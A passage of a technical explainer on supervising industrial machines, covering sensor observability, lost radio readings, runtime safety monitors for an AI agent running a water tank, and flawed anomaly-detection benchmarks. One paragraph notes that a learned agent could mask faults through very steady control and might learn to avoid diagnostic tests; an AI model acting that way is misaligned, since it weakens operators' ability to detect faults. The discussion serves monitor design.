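| One level gauge, inflow meter | Calculated, if the gauge is accurate | Hidden | Looks like an outflow equal to the inflow |
| One level gauge, both flow meters | Measured | Hidden | Exposed |
| One level gauge, both flow meters, float switch at a known height | Measured | Found when water reaches the switch | Exposed |
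| Two level gauges, inflow meter | Calculated while the gauges agree | Exposed, but either gauge could be wrong | Exposed, but either gauge could be wrong |
| Three level gauges, inflow meter | Calculated | Exposed and located | Exposed and located |

A cheap float switch solves the problem of bias because it establishes the true level when the water reaches it. A second flow meter does not help with bias. A switch at the alarm level protects the tank, but the water may not reach it for months, and a bias could persist that long. A switch halfway up checks the gauge at nearly every filling, so a careful designer might fit both.

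Engineers need a computer to find how many faults a larger plant can tolerate, because the direct method may require a rank test for every subset of the sensors. That is about a million tests for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies an easier case. Any linear system has modes, which are patterns of behaviour that each grow or decay at a particular rate. If no two independent modes share the same rate, an engineer only needs to count the sensors that respond to each mode, and correcting q faults requires at least 2q + 1 sensors for every mode. A depot with several tanks falls outside this case because water accumulates in each tank in the same way, so the tanks all have a rate of zero. But if the tanks are independent, the engineer can test them one at a time.

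### Readings that never arrive

So far we have assumed that every reading reaches the supervisor. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) asked how many readings a radio link can lose. The Kalman filter is a standard program that predicts the state from a model, corrects the prediction when a reading arrives, and tracks how large its error is likely to be. When a reading is missing, the filter only predicts. This is mathematically equivalent to receiving a reading with infinite noise, and it reflects the uncertainty much better than repeating the last value does.

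For a machine with a single state quantity, suppose that any error in the estimate grows by a factor a at each step when no reading arrives. Each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that exactly j readings have gone missing since the last arrival is p(1 − p)ʲ, and over those steps the squared error grows by a²ʲ. The average squared error therefore depends on the sum of [a²(1 − p)]ʲ over all j, and this sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1. In other words, for a above 1,

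p > 1 − 1/a²

For a = 1.5, at least 56 percent of readings must arrive. For a = 1.25, the figure is 36 percent. Sinopoli and colleagues report that in simulations of such a system, raising the arrival rate from 30 to 40 percent reduced the error by a factor of about 1,000. Taking readings more often lowers the required share. If a is 1.5 for readings taken every second, it is about 1.22 for readings taken every half second, and the required share falls from 56 to 33 percent.

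Errors grow this way in unstable machines, which move further from their target once they start to leave it. Examples include a balancing robot and a chemical reactor that heats up faster as it gets hotter.

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) shows that the formula's threshold depends on how one measures error, so it isn't a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe links. If one averages the size of the error instead of its square, the requirement becomes p > 1 − 1/a, or 33 percent for a = 1.5. Between 33 and 56 percent, the average error is finite but the average squared error is infinite. Nothing physical changes at either figure. As p falls, long gaps become common enough to dominate first the average squared error and then the average error.

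A supervisor cares only about how often the error exceeds the safety margin, not about either average. Suppose a = 1.5 and the machine can tolerate an error ten times the usual size. Losing six readings in a row is enough to exceed that limit, since 1.5⁶ is about 11. At an arrival rate of 60 percent, which satisfies both formulas, the last six readings will all have been lost at about one step in 244. That is far too often for anything dangerous if there is one reading a second. At 90 percent, it happens at one step in a million. The theorem's threshold is therefore the minimum for the estimate to make sense, and a safe design may need a much higher arrival rate.

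All this assumes that losses are independent, which Sinopoli and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Radio links tend to fail in bursts. A link that loses one reading in ten at random has the same arrival rate as one that goes silent for 2.4 hours every day, but only the first is useful to a balancing robot. It is therefore usually better to specify the longest gap than the average loss. A reading that arrives too late to act on also counts as lost.

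Machines with several state quantities are harder to analyse. For the general case, Sinopoli and colleagues could give only upper and lower limits on the tolerable loss rate. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, later computed the exact value for a much wider class of systems. One difficulty is that the interval between regular readings can match the period of an oscillation. A camera that photographs a swinging load exactly once per swing always shows it in the same place. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, prove that slightly randomising the timing of the readings removes this difficulty, so that the tolerable loss rate depends only on the fastest-growing mode. This takes almost no extra effort, although many industrial systems poll their sensors on a fixed schedule.

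### How many bits a reading needs

A link can also be too slow. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum data rate for an unstable machine. Suppose the supervisor knows that a single state quantity lies within some interval, which becomes a times as wide after one step. A message of R bits can divide the wider interval into 2ᴿ parts and identify the right one. The uncertainty therefore stays bounded only if 2ᴿ is at least a, so the minimum is log₂ a bits per step. For several quantities, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms for all the growing modes, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) recounts.

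For a = 1.5 the minimum is 0.58 bits per step on average. A link that sends the same number of bits at every step must send at least one whole bit, and Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that one is enough for 1 ≤ a < 2. If random disturbances never exceed B, the bit only has to show whether the state is above or below its target, and the controller can then keep the state within B/(1 − a/2) of that target. If disturbances are occasionally huge, some of the bits are used instead to check periodically that the state is still inside its expected range. When the check fails, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the state again.

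Controlling a machine with so little information reduces accuracy. For a = 1.5 the limit is 4B, and for a = 1.9 it is 20B, whereas a controller with perfect readings could stay within B. Few industrial links are too slow to carry one bit per step, so for most machines a link's losses and delays matter far more than its capacity. But when readings are widely spaced, capacity and sampling rate have to be considered together. *On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) shows that, for a channel of fixed capacity, an unstable system has a minimum sampling rate below which no coding scheme can deliver the required accuracy. In one of its examples, a mean squared error of 0.01 requires at least 1.63 readings a second.

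The water tank isn't unstable. If the flows are known, an error of 5 cm in the estimated level is still 5 cm an hour later, so a = 1. The data-rate theorem then gives a minimum of log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and any arrival rate above zero satisfies the formula for lost readings. One bit per reading can control the tank fairly well. If unmetered flows can move the level by up to 3 cm a minute in either direction, and the pump can correct it by 3 cm a minute, a float switch at the target height, read once a minute, keeps the water within 6 cm of the target.

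Readings of such a machine must be frequent enough to limit the error that builds up between them, because the thresholds provide no information about its safety. At full inflow with an unknown outflow, the uncertainty in the level grows by up to 3 cm each minute after a reading. If the supervisor needs to know the level to within 10 cm and the gauge is accurate to 1 cm, the latest reading must never be more than three minutes old.

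The same calculation can account for lost readings. Suppose readings come every five minutes and the water passes the alarm level just after one of them. It reaches the rim 20 minutes later, so only three readings can give a warning. If each reading independently has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, all three will be lost in about one filling out of 1,000. With readings every minute, there are 19 chances to give a warning, and independent losses hardly matter. But if the radio fails for those 20 minutes, no warning arrives on either schedule.

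### Faults that are certain to show

Many faults are events, such as a valve sticking or a switch failing, and engineers often want to know whether they will discover them in time. Meera Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of a diagnosable fault in 1995. They model a machine as a set of discrete conditions, with events that move it from one to another. The monitor can observe some events, such as commands and alarms, but not the faults. A fault is diagnosable if, within some fixed number of events after it occurs, the observable record always becomes one that no healthy machine could have produced. If a faulty machine and a healthy one can produce the same record indefinitely, the fault is undiagnosable.

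The disabled switch at Buncefield fits this description. The liquid in a well-run tank never reaches the high-level switch, so a working switch and a dead one produce the same record for years, and more data from normal operation would not have revealed the fault. Finding it requires a test that makes a working switch and a dead one give different results. The test has to exercise the part that can fail, which the rod test at Texas City did not do.

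The original definition counts events and ignores the time between them. *Detectability and Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems* describes an extension that also uses the delays. With no outflow, a healthy pump raises the tank's level from 2 metres to 3 in about 33 minutes. A worn pump produces the same events in the same order, "pump on" and then "3 metres", but takes perhaps 50 minutes, so only the delay reveals the fault. Delays also matter for the guarantee, because detecting a fault within ten events is no use if the tenth comes after the tank overflows.

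How a machine is controlled affects which faults can be detected. *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 1998) proposes designing the controller and the diagnostic system together, because designing them separately, as engineers usually do, can make faults harder to diagnose. A learned agent can also hide faults by controlling the machine well. If it holds the tank's level almost perfectly steady, a stuck gauge gives nearly the same readings as a working one. Occasional deliberate changes, such as letting the level fall 20 cm and refilling the tank, would test the gauge, the pump and a mid-height float switch in one cycle. An agent trained only to save energy would probably learn to avoid these changes, so the operator would have to require them.

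### Where the theorems stop

Every calculation here assumes a correct model, and small model errors accumulate. If the tank's inflow meter reads 5 percent low at full flow, the predicted level falls behind the true one by 0.15 cm a minute, or 9 cm an hour. After 6 hours and 40 minutes without a trustworthy level reading, the error equals the whole 60 cm between the alarm level and the rim. The same 5 percent error also limits how small a leak we can reliably find by comparing flow with level. For unstable machines, *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the data-rate theorem to models with uncertain parameters. If the growth factor could be anything from 1.4 to 1.6, the link needs a data rate high enough for 1.6.

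Real machines are also nonlinear, which can make their condition easier or harder to determine. If the tank's walls sloped outwards, the water would rise more slowly as the tank filled, so how fast it rose would depend on the true level. A constant gauge bias, which is impossible to find in the straight-sided tank, would then show up as a mismatch between the reading and the rate, but only while water was flowing and only if the flow meters were very accurate. Observability in a nonlinear machine can therefore depend on its current state and on what the controller is doing.

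Researchers have extended several of the definitions to nonlinear systems. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) generalises the test for faulty sensors by checking whether two different states could produce the same readings over a given period. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (2016) reviews data-rate limits for estimating the state of nonlinear systems, where topological entropy replaces log₂ a. Checking such conditions for a whole plant is much harder than calculating a rank. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, holding a nonlinear machine at one point, keeping it inside a safe region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, whereas similar methods handle all three for a linear machine.

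An engineer therefore learns more from a failed test than from a passed one, provided the failure has a physical explanation. The straight-sided tank fails because two different levels produce identical readings, and a better algorithm won't change that. A pass is valid only while the sensors behave as the matrix C describes. At Texas City, the level instrument would have passed the test for a tower filled to its normal height. Once liquid covered the displacer, the entry in C that linked the reading to the level was effectively zero.

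## How can a monitor judge safety when readings are missing or noisy?

Before a machine starts work, an engineer can use an observability test to find out which of its conditions the sensors can distinguish. Once the machine is running, the monitor has to decide from whatever readings have arrived whether the AI agent may carry on. Researchers call this runtime verification, which means checking a running system against a precise statement of what it must never do.

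### Safe, unsafe or unknown

A monitor can avoid guessing when readings are missing or noisy if it can answer "unknown" as well as "safe" or "unsafe". It works out every condition the machine could be in, given the readings. The verdict is safe if all of those conditions are safe, unsafe if none are, and unknown if only some are. For example, suppose the remote water tank has a maximum permitted level and its gauge is accurate to within 5 cm. A reading 8 cm below the limit means safe, one 8 cm above it means unsafe, and one within 3 cm of it means unknown.

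*A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) defines two requirements for a good monitor. It must be sound, meaning that its "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are always correct. A monitor that always answered "unknown" would also be sound, so a good monitor must also be conclusive, answering "unknown" only when the readings fit both possibilities.

Someone still has to decide what the equipment does when the monitor's verdict is "unknown". The Buncefield supervisors in effect treated "unknown" as "safe" when they took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

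### Bounding every level the water could have reached

Suppose the last reading showed the water 15 cm below the limit, and then the radio failed. The water can rise by up to 3 cm a minute, so after five minutes without a reading it could have reached the limit. The monitor can then no longer rule out a breach and has to change its verdict from safe to unknown, even though the tank may be fine and the level may even have fallen.

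The five minutes start when the gauge takes the reading, so a reading that arrives four minutes late leaves only one. A possible gauge error of 1 cm removes another 20 seconds. A monitor meant to prevent a breach must also allow for the time the pump takes to stop. This matters more for machinery than for software because, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) explain in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, an operator can suspend a program that breaks a rule and deal with the error afterwards, but nobody can undo a collision. The monitor therefore has to check that the machine still has a safe way forward, not just that it hasn't collided yet.

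Extra information can slow the growth of the bound. For example, the highest possible level stops rising if a separate meter, and not just the agent's command log, confirms that the inflow has stopped.

Noisy readings can also reveal more together than separately. Finkbeiner and colleagues work with signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules over time, such as "the water level stays between 200 and 230 cm for the next hour". Suppose the gauge has an unknown but fixed offset of up to 10 cm, plus a random error of up to 1 cm, and it reads 235 cm and later 198 cm. Either reading alone could come from a level inside the band. But the readings differ by 37 cm, and the fixed offset doesn't affect that difference. Random error can account for at most 2 cm of it, so the true level must have changed by at least 35 cm. The band is 30 cm wide, so the level was outside it at least once.

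Finkbeiner and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm. It combines the readings, the error limits and the rule into one set of equations and inequalities, and a standard solver checks whether any safe history fits them. The readings in their first illustration don't prove a breach, because 5.7 and 2.6 are compatible with true values of 4.9 and 2.1, both inside the permitted range of 2 to 5. This mistake in the example doesn't affect the algorithm.

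With a model of the machine, the same algorithm can combine readings from either side of a gap. In another example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, a quantity must stay above 0.2, but the machine's dynamics reverse its sign every four steps, apart from small disturbances. The sensor reports only at steps 1 and 5, and each reading on its own is consistent with a safe value. But the quantity can't have been above 0.2 at both steps, so the monitor can declare a breach without any readings in between. One solver took 9.4 milliseconds to establish this. The calculation can be very slow in the worst case, although they argue that this requires sensors that provide almost no information.

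### Monitors that come with a proof

Every bound depends on a model, even if that model is only a maximum rate of rise. Mitsch and Platzer's method checks during operation whether the machine still behaves like its model. It applies to hybrid systems, which combine continuous physics with discrete decisions such as switching a pump on.

Before the machine runs, engineers use proof software to show that the modelled controller can never lead to an unsafe state, even if every reading is wrong by up to a known amount Δ. The software then derives a formula for the monitor to evaluate whenever a new reading arrives. The formula holds if, according to the model, some value within Δ of the previous reading could have led to a value within Δ of the new one. If it holds, the safety proof still applies; otherwise, a fallback controller takes over. The main controller can include machine learning because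 the monitor checks only what the controller does.

Comparing only the latest two readings can miss a slow drift. Suppose the pump is off, every valve is shut, and the gauge is accurate to 1 cm. It reads 200 cm, then 201.5, then 203. Each consecutive pair could come from a constant level, so the pairwise check accepts all three. But the first reading means the level was between 199 and 201 cm, and the third means it was between 202 and 204, so the level can't have been constant. By Mitsch and Platzer's formula, a pairwise check over n steps allows a total deviation of 2Δ(n + 1), which is 22 cm after ten steps here. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a rolling estimator, which keeps only the range of true values that fits the whole record. In this example, the range shrinks to between 200.5 and 201 cm after the second reading, so the estimator detects the drift at the third.

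The fallback protects better against bad commands than against unexpected physical changes, such as leaks or inflows. The monitor can reject a bad command before it reaches the pump, but it can detect an unexpected physical change only from the next reading. The recovery theorem assumes that the fallback starts as soon as the deviation begins. With readings every five minutes, the fallback might start nearly five minutes late.

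Mitsch and Platzer generated monitors for aircraft collision avoidance, a water tank, train control, road traffic and a mobile robot, and simulated the first three. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares the approach with Simplex, an older design in which a trusted controller takes over from a more complex one. The newer monitors also check the physics and come with a proof of correctness. A later paper, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, describes software that converts verified models into machine code. The developers tested the software on a small ground robot and in simulation. There is also a US patent, *Runtime model validation for partially-observable hybrid systems* (2021).

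The proof assumes that no sensor is ever wrong by more than Δ. A gauge that slowly develops a 20 cm bias while the level changes normally would violate that assumption without producing any impossible pair of readings. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer wrote in an earlier paper, *ModelPlex*, that "all bets are off" if the real system doesn't fit the model.

### Keeping a probability for each hidden state

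A bound gives likely and extremely unlikely levels equal weight. A monitor can instead keep a probability for each possible state, predict how those probabilities change, and correct them with each reading. The Kalman filter does this for continuous quantities such as level, while a hidden Markov model does it for a list of distinct states, with a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other.

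Suppose the tank is filling and the monitor puts the chance that the water is already above the alarm level at 10 percent. During each minute of filling, water below the alarm level has a 20 percent chance of passing it. The predicted probability after a minute is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28

Now a reading arrives that shows a normal level. The gauge gives such a reading 95 percent of the time when the level is normal, but also 10 percent of the time when it is high. Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

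(0.28 × 0.10) ÷ (0.28 × 0.10 + 0.72 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04

If the reading never arrives, the probability stays at 28 percent, then rises to 42 and 54 percent over the next two minutes without a reading. The monitor calculates risk by multiplying the probability of each state by the chance that the machine will reach a dangerous state from it within a set time, then adding the results. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

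An AI agent complicates the prediction because nobody knows how often it will choose each command. A Markov decision process leaves these frequencies unspecified and gives each possible command its own set of probabilities. In the example, if the agent keeps the pump off for two minutes without readings and the level doesn't change, the probability stays at 10 percent. If the agent fills the tank the whole time, the probability reaches 42 percent, which is the figure a cautious monitor uses.

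Tracking all the possibilities soon becomes impractical. Some models with 2n + 1 states require the monitor to track 2ⁿ sets of probabilities, so 41 states can require about a million. Discarding small probabilities isn't safe, because a later reading may show that an improbable state was the true one. A faster method lays the model out over the length of the record and calculates the worst-case risk directly. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the record, but its memory use still increases with every reading.

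These methods also need someone to supply the probabilities, but a precise model isn't always available, as Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2025) point out. Their paper, *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, presents a framework for learning monitors under that uncertainty and reports initial results on simulated autonomous systems.

### Learning to predict danger from examples

One option is to train a neural network to predict danger directly from the readings. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, simulated tens of thousands of examples for each of six systems and labelled each example by whether danger followed within a fixed time. They compared this direct approach with a two-step version that first estimated the system's true states.

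One of the systems consists of three connected water tanks whose levels must stay between 4.5 and 5.5 units. The two-step monitor was right in 98.9 percent of 10,000 test cases. In 56 of its 107 errors, it missed a danger. A second program, trained to recognise doubtful predictions, flagged 52 of those 56. In total it flagged about 10 percent of all predictions, and an operator would have to treat all of these as "unknown".

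The monitor uses a technique called conformal prediction to determine when its verdict should be "unknown". The developers hold back some examples with known answers and measure how poorly the network's output fits each true answer. For a new case, the monitor keeps each possible answer, safe or unsafe, unless it fits much worse than the true answers did in the held-back examples. If both answers remain, the verdict is unknown. At a 95 percent setting, the remaining answers include the correct one in about 95 percent of cases.

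That guarantee is an average over all cases, so it offers less assurance about rare dangers. If danger occurs in one case in 100, a monitor could answer "safe" every time and still be right 99 percent of the time. The guarantee also requires new cases to be interchangeable with the held-back ones, and successive readings from a running machine aren't, because each depends on the last. When Cairoli and colleagues trained and tested on continuous sequences, the two-step tank monitor's accuracy fell to 95.7 percent, and it flagged 23.5 percent of its predictions. Its answers included the correct one 93.6 percent of the time, a little short of 95. Increasing the sensor noise beyond the training level lowered accuracy and led the monitor to flag more predictions. A sudden increase in flags could therefore be a warning that conditions have changed.

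In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) learn a hidden Markov model from simulator runs and record how much data supports each part of it. Their model gives each transition a range of probabilities. If the simulator has visited a state only three times and nothing bad followed, an ordinary learned model may put the danger at zero, but the range in their model stays wide. The monitor calculates risk using the values in the ranges that make it highest.

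Skurka and colleagues compare their monitor's result with that of an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities but has only the same readings. Even the ideal monitor makes mistakes, because the readings give only partial information. They prove that if their probability ranges contain the true values, their monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. The ranges also narrow towards the true values as the amount of simulated data grows without limit, if the model contains the right states.

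In one benchmark, an aircraft approaches a runway that ground vehicles may cross, and the monitor estimates the collision risk from noisy vehicle positions. The table shows error rates averaged over every alarm threshold from 0 to 1. Even the ideal monitor has a high miss rate because the average includes the highest thresholds, at which a monitor rarely raises an alarm. The other monitors are therefore best judged by how close their error rates come to the ideal monitor's.

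| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 72.5% | 16.4% |
| Learned model with probability ranges | 71.3% | 17.4% |
| Simple regression | 74.8% | 16.5% |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 38.3% | 50.3% |

The neural monitor in this comparison, Cairoli and colleagues' method, missed fewer dangers, but only by raising far more false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to its assumption that the same state always leads to the same future, whereas the vehicles here move partly at random. In a separate test with two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk for almost half the records, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it.

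When the learner has no access to some of the machine's variables, the proof that the ranges converge doesn't apply. In one such test, on a version of snakes and ladders, the monitor underestimated some risks. On the largest airport models, none of the methods came close to the ideal monitor, and one model with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. By comparison, 15 valves that are each open or shut have 32,768 possible combinations. Skurka and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Zhao, Hoxha and others that adapts conformal prediction to differences between training and operating conditions.

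### What breaks each guarantee

| Method | What it guarantees | Wrong model | Correlated losses | Fault outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on possible states | Never calls an unsafe machine safe | Fails if the level can rise faster than assumed | Guarantee holds, with more "unknown" verdicts | Fails if a sensor error exceeds its stated limit |
| Proved monitor with fallback | Machine stays safe while it matches the model | Detected only if readings show the mismatch | Later detection | Fails if a sensor error exceeds its stated limit |
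| Worst-case probabilities | Never underestimates the risk implied by the readings | Fails | Fails unless the model includes them | Fails |
| Learned probability ranges | At least as cautious as the ideal monitor | Fails if states are missing or ranges exclude the truth | Fails unless the model includes them | Fails |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | Correct answer included at a set average rate | Fails if training examples are unrepresentative | Fails unless the examples include them | Fails |

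Correlated losses matter because a missing reading can itself be evidence. In the earlier example, a missing reading left the probability of high water at 28 percent, which is right only if the radio is equally likely to fail at any water level. Suppose high water can reach the radio's power supply, so that a reading goes missing half the time when the level is high and 5 percent of the time when it is normal. Bayes' rule then raises the probability from 28 to about 80 percent. A monitor whose model omits this link would keep its estimate at 28 percent and miss the warning.

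A stuck gauge is worse because the monitor in the example treats each repeated value as independent evidence. If the gauge keeps showing a normal level, the estimated chance of high water settles at about 3 percent, however long the pump runs. Adding "gauge stuck" as another hidden state would help, because a flat reading during filling would then raise the estimated chance that the gauge is stuck. But the designer has to anticipate the fault, and the sensors have to be able to reveal it.

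### Needless stops or rare misses

A monitor that uses cautious bounds will make some stops that turn out to be unnecessary, while one that uses probabilities will allow occasional breaches. Suppose a company has many tanks like this one, and 2,000 times a year the radio fails for between 5 and 7.5 minutes when the water is 15 cm below the limit. Past records show that the level rises faster than 2 cm a minute in only 1 in 1,000 fillings.

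A monitor that uses the 3 cm bound stops the pump every time, or 2,000 times a year, and almost all of those stops are needless. A monitor that accepts a one-in-1,000 risk can wait seven and a half minutes, the time the level takes to rise 15 cm at 2 cm a minute. This avoids all 2,000 stops but allows up to about two breaches a year. On cost alone, the cautious monitor is better only if a breach costs more than about 1,000 needless stops. A petrol spill could easily cost that much, though a little spilled water probably wouldn't.

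The calculation holds only if fast fillings are no more common during radio failures than at other times. A storm could knock out the radio and also stop farmers from drawing water for irrigation, so the tank would fill faster while readings were missing. If all the failures happened in storms and one in 20 fillings during storms was fast, the same monitor could allow 100 breaches a year instead of two. The 3 cm bound would still hold, because it assumes that nothing flows out.

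Needless stops also make operations less safe. Some machines, such as aircraft, can't simply stop, and people learn to ignore or disable a monitor that keeps interrupting them, much as the Texas City crews ignored their first high-level alarm. A site can reduce the conflict by using probabilities for early warnings, which prompt someone to check the tank, and a fixed bound for the final cut-off. A float switch wired directly to the pump would help more, because it could stop the pump at the right level without the radio, and the monitor would no longer have to stop the pump whenever the radio went silent.

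## How well does anomaly detection work on industrial sensor data?

Anomaly detection, unlike most of the monitors described so far, doesn't need someone to define the danger in advance or model how the machine could reach it. A program learns from past records what a plant's readings normally look like, and raises an alarm when new readings look different. This suits plants that have years of ordinary records and almost no recorded accidents, and it can in principle catch a fault that nobody thought of. But many published scores exaggerate how well it works, and when real hazards are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

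### From residual to alarm

Engineers train a detector on a record of normal operation. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) points out that industrial plants are unusually predictable because they mostly repeat the same tasks, and that such a detector needs no examples of attacks. Some detectors predict the next reading from recent ones. Others compress a stretch of readings from all the sensors into a few numbers, then try to restore the readings from them. A detector that has learned only normal patterns usually restores abnormal ones badly.

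The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted or reconstructed one. When it passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Process plants have long used principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses readings using straight-line relations between sensors. An autoencoder is a neural network that also compresses readings, but it can learn curved relations as well.

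A threshold on single readings is slow to catch a small, lasting error. Suppose a detector predicts the level in the remote water tank from accurate flow meters, starting from a level that a float switch has confirmed. Noise in the gauge gives the residuals a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the alarm sounds when a residual is above 3 cm. A gauge with no drift triggers a false alarm about once in 740 readings. Once the gauge has slowly drifted to read 1 cm too high, the alarm takes another 44 readings on average to sound.

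A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence instead. After each reading with residual r, it updates a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (S + r − 0.5 cm)

The alarm sounds when the total, S, passes 5 cm. When the gauge is healthy, the residuals average zero, so the subtraction pulls the total back down. If the gauge reads 1 cm high, the total grows by about 0.5 cm per reading, and the alarm sounds after about 10 readings instead of 44. False alarms are also slightly rarer, at about one in 930 readings. A second total with the signs reversed catches a gauge that reads low.

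The test also adds up the model's errors. If the inflow meter reads 5 percent low at full flow, the test flags a working gauge as faulty within about 12 minutes.

### What the detectors are tested on

Researchers compare industrial detectors mainly on a few public datasets. Three come from testbeds, small research plants that their operators deliberately attacked. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes two of these, Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) and Water Distribution (WADI), both at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The third, Hardware-in-the-loop Augmented ICS (HAI), connects real equipment to a simulation. The largest dataset of real faults comes from the European Space Agency (ESA). *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues,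 2024) describes how spacecraft engineers and machine-learning experts labelled it.

| Test set | What it records | Channels | What counts as an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage water treatment: 7 normal days, 4 with attacks | 51 | 36 attacks |
| WADI | Three-stage water distribution: 14 normal days, 2 with attacks | 127 | Several attacks |
| HAI | Industrial equipment joined to a simulation | Varies by version | Deliberate attacks |
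| ESA Mission 1 | 14 years of spacecraft telemetry | 76, of which 58 monitored | 118 anomalies, with 78 rare but normal events labelled separately |
| ESA Mission 2 | 3.5 years of spacecraft telemetry | 100, of which 47 monitored | 31 anomalies, with 613 rare but normal events labelled separately |

A single long attack in SWaT affects many published results. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that it lasted 598 minutes, while every other attack lasted less than 30. It fills more than half of the time labelled as anomalous, so a detector can score well by catching it and missing most of the rest. Anomalies also make up 12 percent of SWaT's test record, whereas anomalies and rare normal events together make up only 1.8 and 0.58 percent of all data points in the two ESA missions.

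Those events are manoeuvres, resets and calibrations that the engineers expected or planned. A reset can be normal if someone commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did. Many general papers on anomaly detection use records from computer servers and two NASA spacecraft rather than any of the industrial datasets.

### How random scores came to look excellent

Precision is the share of flagged readings that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous readings that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into one score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

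For years, most researchers applied "point adjustment" before calculating F1. If a detector flags any reading during an event, point adjustment counts every reading in that event as flagged. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an operator look and find the whole event. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

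Kim and colleagues tested point adjustment on random anomaly scores in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021). On the SWaT dataset, the random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 with point adjustment, as good as the best published detectors, and 0.216 without it.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same figures. If a program flags 1 percent of readings at random, and an attack lasts ten minutes with one reading a second, the chance of at least one flag among the 600 readings is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent. Point adjustment then counts all 600 as detected. If attacks fill 12 percent of the record, recall is almost perfect, precision is about 93 percent, and F1 is about 0.96. The unadjusted F1 of 0.216 takes no skill either, because a program that flags every reading scores about 0.21.

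Researchers have since proposed many replacement measures. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors can get misleadingly high scores on those too. In a single run, they mostly can't. Even on the most vulnerable measure, affiliation-F1, a random detector reached 90 percent of the best real detector's score on at most 11 percent of the test series. But when random detectors were run repeatedly and only the best result was reported, three attempts were enough to produce a misleadingly high affiliation-F1 score on a quarter of the series, and 41 attempts were enough on 98 percent. Scores on measures built from precision and recall hardly changed. A buyer comparing detectors should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tried.

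Some newer scores put a buffer around each event, so that a slightly early or late alarm still earns credit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer also gives random alarms more to hit, and proposes correcting for this:

adjusted score = (score − random score) ÷ (perfect score − random score)

For example, a detector that scores 0.70 where random alarms score 0.55 gets an adjusted score of 0.33.

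None of this measures how early an alarm comes, which matters most for safety. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version of point adjustment that counts an event as detected only if the detector flags it within the first k readings. The tank gives one reading a minute and takes 20 minutes to fill from the alarm level to the rim, so detection within a k of 5 would leave at least 15 minutes to act. The choice of score is still unsettled, and *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, presented at a 2026 conference, concludes that nobody can yet say which detection methods are best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

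### Simple detectors against neural networks

Much of the apparent advantage of complex detectors disappeared once researchers stopped relying on point adjustment. In *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022) built basic detectors, such as one that checks whether a reading stays within its past range. These performed about as well as complex published methods on four industrial data sets. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) reported a similar result on 1,070 series from 40 data sets, where statistical methods and simple neural networks often beat more complex ones.

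*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) is the most informative recent comparison for plant operators. Blakely, at Argonne National Laboratory, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process with 53 channels and a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143. He altered records of normal operation from both in the same ways, keeping the changes too small to trip an ordinary limit alarm. He fixed the false alarm rate at 0.1 percent, or about three a day for a detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds. The table shows the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

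| Alteration | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
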